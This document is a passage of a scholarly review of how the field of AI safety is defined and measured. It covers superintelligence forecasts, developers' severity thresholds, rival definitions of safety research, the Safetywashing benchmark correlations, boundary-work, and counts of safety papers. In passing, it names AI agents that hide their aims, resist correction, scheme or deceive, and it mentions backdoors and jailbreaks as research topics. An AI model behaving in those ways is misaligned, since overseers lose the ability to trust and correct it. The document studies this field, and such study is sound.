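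Others have moved in the same direction. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

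Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on the same podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

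Even Erdil's estimate makes the date a poor way to divide the field. Someone who starts a career in 2026 will still be in mid-career in 2040, and a 10% chance of upheaval within three years is far too high to leave the problem to the next generation. Patel notes that the two agree on the need for a workable plan. A list that put present harms under "near-term" and superintelligence under "long-term" would now label as long-term several problems that some forecasters expect within a few years.

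People still disagree about severity. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. The debate was also about how well AI systems would treat people once they were far more numerous and capable, and whether the fairly good behaviour of current models is evidence about that. Two people could agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and still disagree about whether it will be a catastrophe. Critics who used to rely on a distant date therefore need a different argument.

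In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it does not mean predictable either, and explain why a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's is hard to find. On their view, a sensible list would treat AI's dangers much like those of earlier powerful technologies and would have no special class for rebellion by machines.

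In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework, provided there is no future discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself. Lifland and colleagues expect that event in 2027, so the two sides may soon have evidence about their main disagreement. Narayanan also argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Like Prunkl and Whittlestone, he separates the date of a capability from the date of its effects. This is reasonable for jobs, because employers have to reorganise before anything changes, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

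### Severity thresholds in practice

AI developers separate risks by severity in their frontier safety frameworks. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks differ in name and structure but converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Each danger has a trigger for stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs more protection against theft and misuse before release if it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

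Most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. If a model began to disadvantage Black applicants for housing or jobs, these frameworks would not require the developer to act. *Whose Safety?* notes two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

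Developers usually omit discrimination, perhaps because triggers suit dangers that appear when a model gains a new ability, whereas weak models can discriminate as badly as strong ones. But NVIDIA's wording shows that a developer can instead base a threshold on the number of people affected. The omission is therefore partly a technical convenience and partly a choice about which harms matter most.

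The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) draws the line slightly differently. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, it specifies four dangers that signatories must always assess:

| Systemic risk in the Code | Usual counterpart in developers' frameworks |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Weapons |
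| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Cyber offence | Offensive cyber operations |
| Harmful manipulation | None among the three common dangers |

Harmful manipulation means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It is the first harm in Kasirzadeh's story, so the Code gives one accumulative danger the same standing as biological weapons. Discrimination is not among the four systemic risks, but signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

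Both approaches mostly examine one developer's models at a time. This makes sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it is less suited to harms that accumulate across many systems, because each system's contribution can stay below every threshold. The model that decides where to open pharmacies would trigger none of these rules, and neither would a hundred similar models in banks, schools and hospitals.

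## Which research counts as safety work

Suppose a researcher shows that the pharmacy chain's model neglects poor districts. Whether this counts as AI safety research can determine which conferences accept the paper, which foundations fund further work, and whether a parliamentary committee on AI safety calls the researcher as a witness. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of drawing the boundary and defend the widest.

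### Three conceptions

On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, it must address catastrophic risk from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it must use the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

| Research project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
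|---|---|---|---|
| Checking which districts the shop model neglects | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |
| Testing a taxi's pedestrian detector on unusual images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arguing about whether intelligent agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing new forms of political representation with AI | No | No | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that they apply a narrower one in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks.

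The Safety Conception still leaves out some research with goals other than reducing harm. Examples include studying who may legitimately hold power, seeking justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and designing new forms of political representation.

### The argument for the widest conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean, rather than what people already mean by it. They think a good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that adopting it should help reduce harm from AI.

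The argument from unity starts with the variety of the field, which includes philosophy about whether agents would seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs. These have little in common except the aim of preventing harm. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the technical work, because most of it uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophy, along with proposals such as licences for powerful models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any narrower definition would exclude related work like this, while any wider one would add unrelated projects.

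To test how useful each conception is, they imagine a research community for each of the three. Each community funds the projects and consults the experts that seem most likely to advance its goal. The community with the widest goal can choose any project that would reduce harm. The other two will probably prevent less harm, because they must pass over some of those projects however much good the projects would do.

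Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that the Catastrophic Conception requires people who experiment on existing models to argue that their results will carry over to future systems. Two papers could report similar experiments, and only the one that included this argument would count as safety research. Most people who make this argument already accept the Catastrophic Conception.

They recommend that research on social harms appear in the same journals and conferences as research on catastrophic harms, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support safety projects that never mention catastrophe.

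### Aims, results and focus

A definition based on aims includes projects that fail. This is not a serious problem, since a trial of a drug that turns out not to work is still medical research. If only successful projects counted, nobody could tell whether a project was safety work until it was over.

A more troubling problem is that almost anyone can claim the right aim. A company that trains a larger model can sincerely say that it wants its chatbot to give fewer wrong doses. The Safety Conception then offers no obvious way to separate safety research from ordinary product development.

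A shared aim may also not be enough to unite a field. Cars harm people through crashes, exhaust fumes and lack of exercise, but a lung specialist would learn little at a conference on crash tests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of hate speech and bombs shows that some social and catastrophic harms have a common cause. The connection is weaker between a model that chooses shop locations from sales figures and an agent that hides its aims. Specialists in each need their own methods and reviewers, though they could have these in separate subfields of one discipline.

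The argument from usefulness has a larger gap. A community that ranks every project correctly can't do worse than one that considers only some of them, but this is true of any restriction. Real funders make mistakes, some of them predictable. Suppose a foundation has ten grants, and its reviewers favour projects with measurable results, which are more common in work on discrimination than in work on loss of control. If the foundation reserves four grants for loss of control, it will sometimes reject a better project, but it may still prevent more harm overall. The argument also ignores research outside the AI safety community. If a separate field already works on discrimination, a narrow safety field loses less by excluding it.

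Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a wide field would neglect catastrophic risk. They reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work, though they suspect that it does not. This is a good answer to the charge that their definition is biased against work on catastrophes, but it is not enough for a funder, who still has to compare a measured reduction in discrimination with a small and uncertain change in the risk of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not say how to make that comparison, and they give no estimate to support their suspicion.

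### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a stricter way to separate safety research from product development. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They wanted to know whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are just the ones with more general ability.

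They began with 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into a single capability score. The score is a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the 26 chat models in the study, it captured about 71%. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

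ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the last two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. A correlation near 100% means that more capable models almost always score better on the safety test, and a negative correlation means that they tend to score worse. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

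| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
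| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, but a benchmark's topic was a poor guide to whether it was one of them. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves.

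Even the choice of formula could matter, as it did for calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often events happen. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, RMS calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always knows whether it will rain. But the Brier score is the average squared error, which is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second, so it measures accuracy as well as calibration.

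These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because newer systems have long overtaken the models tested, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Developers with the most money for capability may also spend the most on safety, which would make the two scores rise together even if the work was separate. That probably doesn't fully explain the correlations, because TruthfulQA's was 69.7% even among base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots.

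Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should have clearly defined goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

Later writers have worried about related incentives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "safety-washing" slightly differently, to mean a company's talk about safety while it resists effective regulation. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) suggest that companies work on factual errors partly because customers want products they can trust, which would help explain why truthfulness improved along with capability. They also reviewed technical documents for seven series of models from 2022 to 2025 and found little about chatbot addiction or about people losing skills by relying on chatbots. A company has little commercial reason to help customers use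 its product less. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions.

### Can a better model be safety work?

If a more capable model halves the number of wrong doses that a pharmacy's chatbot gives, fewer children fall ill. Under the Safety Conception, the research behind that model could count as safety work. Ren and colleagues would object that pharmacies already pay for accuracy, so the improvement would probably have come anyway. The same model may also contain more information that a poisoner could use, as the WMDP results suggest, so the total risk might not fall.

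Both sides have a point, because what counts as safety work is a separate question from what safety money should fund. A gain in capability can reduce a real harm and still be a poor use of that money, just as a profitable drug is still medicine even if a charity has no need to pay for it. The criterion in *Safetywashing* therefore works better as a rule for spending than as a definition of the field.

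The criterion sorts research by its goal, so the same method can pass for one goal and fail for another. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers mostly fails when success is measured by preference, because people prefer more capable models. But the same training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability. If pharmacists reward correct doses, the result is hard to separate from general improvement, but it is easier to separate if they reward refusals to help a poisoner.

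Human feedback might also make models more sycophantic, because people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy got worse as chat models became more capable, but the trend was almost as strong among base models, so chat training alone cannot explain it.

The criterion can't yet be applied to interpretability, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Researchers could build one by hiding backdoors in models of different strengths and counting how many a team finds with its interpretability tools. If the same tools found more backdoors in stronger models, some of the progress would come from models becoming more capable. If only better tools helped, research on those tools would count as safety work. Until such a benchmark exists, a funder who applied the criterion strictly would have no basis for supporting interpretability. This is a serious weakness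 in the criterion, because new lines of research usually begin without benchmarks.

The Safety Conception has the opposite difficulty with interpretability, because whether a project counts as safety work depends on why someone wants the explanation. Looking inside a model for signs of deception clearly aims to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that explaining a decision to the person it affects, so that they can understand or challenge it, need not have that aim. But Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives a case where the two aims are hard to separate. If an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her gender and gives no explanation, she may never learn that she has grounds for complaint. Giving her the explanation she is owed could also reveal a fault that harms many other applicants.

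### Boundary-work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists decide such questions in practice. He used "boundary-work" to mean describing science to the public in ways that set it apart from other activities, often to win authority or money.

Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted more public support for research. Tyndall called science practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion. But when he compared it with engineering, he called it theoretical and said its value did not depend on practical uses. He chose whichever description helped his case, but Gieryn did not think he was dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical.

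Gieryn found that professions do boundary-work when they want to extend their authority into another's territory, exclude rivals who claim to belong, or protect their independence by placing blame elsewhere. Anatomists in Edinburgh, for instance, excluded phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from bumps on their skulls, partly by arguing that phrenological theories were too vague to test.

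*Safetywashing* contains boundary-work of this second kind. Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, contrast "empirical science" with "word games" and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research on machine learning. The resemblance to the Edinburgh dispute doesn't show that they are wrong, since the anatomists there were right about phrenology.

AI companies also draw boundaries around what counts as safety. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by searching the companies' websites for seven words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety". They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but rarely made clear who would be accountable for actual harm.

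Gieryn's three occasions fit several of their examples. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This makes building powerful models a qualification for shaping safety, and most university researchers and campaigners lack that qualification. Google protected its independence by advising governments to be cautious about changing liability rules for AI. *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) describes blame moving outwards in discussions of human-like chatbots, where people use the language of "AI safety" to present harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake.

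OpenAI also described safety in two ways, much as Tyndall described science. It reported spending more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, which reassures customers by suggesting that a careful company can do the work in advance. It also wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which is a reason to release a model and learn from its use, and which prepares customers for failures. Both statements are plausible.

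De and colleagues are sometimes too quick to read such statements as resistance to oversight. They emphasize Anthropic's request that regulation be "surgical", although in the same document the company urged governments to act promptly. Their method depends on interpretation, as they acknowledge, and public documents cannot show how a company makes decisions in private.

Critics of the companies also do boundary-work. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson observed that major AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the usual technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Accepting their argument would extend the authority of social scientists and others who study technology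 in its setting. As with the anatomists, that isn't evidence against the argument, which should be judged on cases such as those in which a model passed its tests and the product still harmed children.

Vagueness can also be useful, because people who disagree about what "safe" means can still support the same institute or attend the same summit, though their disagreement may matter once the institute has to set a budget. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups share but understand differently. Its examples of these different understandings are California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a model could satisfy either one while failing the other.

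### The case for narrow boundaries

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) collected arguments against a wide definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making banks' AI lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti added, as an analogy, that the American workplace safety agency would have less time for dangerous machines if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. Albergotti also feared that disputes over diversity in AI-generated pictures would draw safety work on biological weapons into the same political fight.

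Nelson replied in the same article that AI safety had always covered a broad mixture of problems, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Albergotti instead writes that the term had belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe for most of the previous decade. Each side thus presents its own boundary as the original one. In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris took the broad view and called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", as Chen (2023) reports in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*.

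Later events give the political argument some support. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work eleven months after Albergotti's article, and its work on dangerous abilities continued. Dropping the contested subject may have protected the rest. But one case cannot show that a broader institute would have failed. People who study bias also lost a possible source of support.

Neglected work on social harms can need the same protection. Albergotti notes that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its larger Trust and Safety team. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to stop separating ethics from safety, but when a small team joins a large one, the large team's priorities may take over. Research on chatbot addiction would count as safety work under the widest definition, but it could still receive nothing because it would have to compete with all other safety work.

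The case for narrow boundaries is therefore strongest for budgets and teams. It is weaker as a reason to reserve the word "safety", since a funder who wants to prevent extinction can say exactly that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are most convincing about the benefits of researchers reading one another's work and giving evidence to the same committees, neither of which requires a shared budget. A foundation could invite the researcher who studied the pharmacy chain's model and one who studies deceptive agents to the same conference, and pay them from separate funds.

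## How the chosen definition changes the measured field

Several researchers have counted published papers to estimate how large the AI safety field is and which topics it covers. They first had to decide which papers were about safety, and those decisions explain many of the differences between their results.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines which risks safety researchers study. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller) examines whether safety and ethics researchers work together. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro) compares the harms, methods and evidence in the two fields, and how each deals with racism.

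| Study | Where the papers came from | How the researchers chose them | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, up to November 2023 | A keyword search, then reading | 383 on safety |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020 to 2025 (102,329 papers) | 216 keywords, then a language model | 6,442 on safety or ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of 10 conferences, 2020 to 2025 (69,290 papers) | A language model in two stages | 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics |

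### The effect of the search words

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers that contained both a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

They sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as a classifier learning from wrongly labelled images. The next largest were lack of monitoring, system misspecification, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included papers on agents that resist correction and the few that discuss existential risk directly.

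Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that this variety challenges the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, and they describe the field as a continuation of older work on technology safety. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a credible agenda should still consider unlikely catastrophes but give prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce.

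The count shows that many researchers work on ordinary faults and give safety as their reason. The order of the eight types is less informative, because the search used the word "robust", which people who study noisy data use often. Searching for "control" or "deception" instead would probably have produced a different order.

The same two researchers later expanded their collection for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, adding 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers. These included preprints (papers released before peer review) and work from Anthropic, METR and MIRI. System misspecification then replaced noise and outliers as the most common type. Within "lack of monitoring", one of the most frequent topics was instrumental goals, such as gaining power.

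Including preprints and company papers therefore seems to change the measured field, but it is hard to say by how much, because the new collection also extended 20 months later, to July 2025, and the researchers had revised some categories. They also picked organisations known for safety research, so the mix of topics may not match that of the whole field.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller gave each paper a score, the number of safety keywords in it divided by the number of safety and ethics keywords together:

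score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 count as "pure" safety, those that score 0 as "pure" ethics, and everything in between as "mixed". Each author's score is based on all of that author's papers.

They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% were between two people in the same group, either safety or ethics. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

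Part of this separation follows from the method. When two people write a paper about jailbreaks, the paper creates a tie between them and also moves both their scores towards safety. A pure safety author can't be tied to a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would change at least one of their labels. Every tie between the two groups must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, and Roytburg and Miller must have assigned such people to one side or the other. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so Roytburg and Miller overstate their finding when they write that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

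Roytburg and Miller checked the result against networks with shuffled labels and networks with rearranged ties. Both checks break the link between an author's label and the papers that produced it, so neither measures how much separation that link creates. A fairer test would label two co-authors using only papers they did not write together.

Their other results suggest a weaker division. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. The high share therefore mostly reflects a few people having very many co-authors. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author can reach each other in five steps, below the 21.5% expected by chance. But the share was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers are at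 least as disconnected from each other as from safety researchers.

Safety papers may be becoming more like ethics papers. *Bridging the Gap* found that the two groups' titles and abstracts grew more similar over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound similar.

### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro compared their classifications of 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's. This comparison is the clearest evidence of how much a definition matters, because both classifications cover the same papers. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first stage classified the papers in each of Roytburg and Miller's groups.

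| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams largely agree on which papers count as ethics, but Silva and Oduro classify only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. Agreement was 96.6% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and 37.3% at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

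Roytburg and Miller told their language model that safety research is about making advanced AI "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". Their safety keywords included "testing", "out-of-distribution" and "explainability". This scope is close to the broad agenda of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

Silva and Oduro limited safety research to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one in developers' frontier safety frameworks. They put ordinary reliability work in a separate class, partly to guard against safetywashing.

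They also wrote scope rules for borderline cases. The next table applies the rules, and Roytburg and Miller's definitions, to some invented projects.

| Research project | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sticker that hides a pedestrian from a taxi's detector | Reliability | Safety |
| Writing a prompt that gets a pharmacy's chatbot to help a poisoner | Safety | Safety |
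| Finding out how a tiny experimental network does arithmetic | Safety | Safety |
| Explaining to a job applicant why a model rejected her | Ethics | Ethics or safety |
| Training a model on patients' records without exposing them | Ethics | Ethics |
| Extracting patients' records from a language model | Safety | Probably ethics |
| Measuring stereotypes in a chatbot's answers | Ethics | Ethics |
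| Testing whether users can get past the chatbot's filter for racist answers | Safety | Ethics or safety |

The sticker and the prompt are both adversarial attacks, but Silva and Oduro count research on such attacks as safety only if the target is a language model or an agent. If the target is a narrow vision model, they count it as reliability. The rule makes sense if danger comes from highly capable systems. A safety engineer would find it strange, because the sticker could soon kill someone, while the tiny network could not hurt anyone.

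The 32.1% in general machine learning has a different explanation. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety terms in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, an agent avoids actions for which it has little data, which may simply help it score better.

Even 27.3% overstates the overlap with Silva and Oduro's final list, because the comparison uses the results of their first stage. In the second stage, the model judged whether safety was a main goal of each paper or only a side note, and 68.8% of the safety papers passed. If the matched papers passed at the same rate, fewer than one in five of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers would be on the final list.

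The set produced by the broader definition does not include every paper in the narrower set. Going by the percentages in the first table, about 680 of the matched papers were safety papers in Silva and Oduro's first stage, but that stage found 3,172 safety papers altogether. Some of the others come from the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller did not have. Many of the rest must have failed to match a keyword, failed the language model's check or appeared under a slightly different title.

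### How fast is safety research growing?

Silva and Oduro found that the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025.

The scope rules probably account for some of this growth. Over the same years, many researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. If a team attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, its earlier work would count as reliability and its later work as safety, even though its subject had changed little. The shift in topics fits this explanation. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, testing and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%.

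Chalkidis and Søgaard counted papers at several of the same conferences by keyword, and included subjects such as hate speech and factual errors. In their count, safety's share of papers rose by a third, from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. In Silva and Oduro's count, it more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, from 1.5% to 6.4%. Both counts show growth, but a funder who saw only one would get a very different idea of how fast the field is growing.

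The second stage adds some uncertainty to Silva and Oduro's figures. To check it, they had another language model judge a sample, and the two models agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety or ethics was a main goal. Since most papers pass, two models could agree often without judging well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

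Chance agreement was about 72%, so agreement corrected for chance was (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, which researchers usually call moderate. One of the two researchers then reviewed the 34 disagreements and agreed with the original model in 29. Skipping this stage would raise the number of safety papers by 45%, but the upward trend would remain.

### Twenty-eight papers on four dangers

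Most of the 2,182 safety papers are about one of three topics: interpretability (761), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Only 28, or 1.3%, are mainly about one of the subjects most closely associated with catastrophe: scheming and deception (14), evaluations of dangerous capabilities (11), control (2) and biological risk (1). Silva and Oduro conclude that the dangers behind the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

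The figure is low partly because each paper counts under one main topic. A paper on detecting deception from a model's internals could go under interpretability, and one on extracting weapon instructions from a model could go under red-teaming. Concern about loss of control also motivates much of the work on scalable oversight (113 papers), agent foundations (37), monitoring (18) and "model organisms" (3), models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Adding those four topics brings the total to 199 papers, or 9%.

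The choice of sources also affects which work is counted. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, journals, workshops, company reports, and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are often benchmarks, so leaving out those tracks could affect them more than other work. *Safetywashing* appeared in such a track at NeurIPS, so it is not among the 2,182. Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them would not qualify either.

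*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues began with OpenAlex, a large open research database, but it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Company researchers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues did not count scheming or control papers separately, so their figures cannot be used to determine how many papers Silva and Oduro missed.

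The studies also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe both online forums as central to AI safety discussion in some communities. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints too, because they are unreviewed and because many later appear at conferences and would count twice.

If the missing sources contain as many safety papers as Silva and Oduro found, and one in ten is mainly about the four dangers, they would add 218 papers to the 28 and raise the combined share from 1.3% to about 5.6%. The true share could be much higher if the missing literature is larger or more specialised than this. The 1.3% figure is good evidence that main conference tracks contained little work centred on these dangers up to 2025, but weak evidence about how many people were studying them.

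### Studying models and studying people

Silva and Oduro also recorded which methods researchers in each field used. A paper could use several, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that a program calculates | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Designing attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
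| Studies of people as a method | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from people who took part | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Auditing a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The difference in coverage of model internals comes largely from the definitions, since the scope rules put most interpretability research under safety. The definitions also partly explain the difference in coverage of attacks on language models. Audits have their own heading in the ethics taxonomy, although third-party evaluation also appears in the safety taxonomy.

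The near absence of human participants from safety research is harder to explain by how the field is defined. A study of whether pharmacists notice when a chatbot deceives them would count as both safety research and a human study. Ethics researchers also rarely study people, but they do so about ten times as often as safety researchers.

Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap by a different method. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of the high-risk areas they examined, which included medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to publish research on harm from their own products, while outside researchers lack the data. The gap also exists partly because some dangers have not happened yet, so there are no cases in deployed systems to study.

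### Whose harm counts

Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11.3% of the safety abstracts, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. The coding rules widen this gap. They define ethics papers as papers about harm to people and groups, and they don't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. An abstract that mentions only human extinction would therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people.

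The results about race have the same difficulty. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The rules usually put social bias under ethics, so the finding that research on race belongs to ethics is, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge, "partly true by construction".

They therefore offer three measures that they consider independent of the class labels. One of them, how often safety papers discuss race at all, still depends on which papers the rules left in the safety class. The other two are better. Among 254 papers that focus on race, only three abstracts describe racial harm in safety vocabulary, with or without ethics vocabulary. And 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Even these two measures are not completely independent, because the model coded race only in papers it had already classed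 as safety or ethics.

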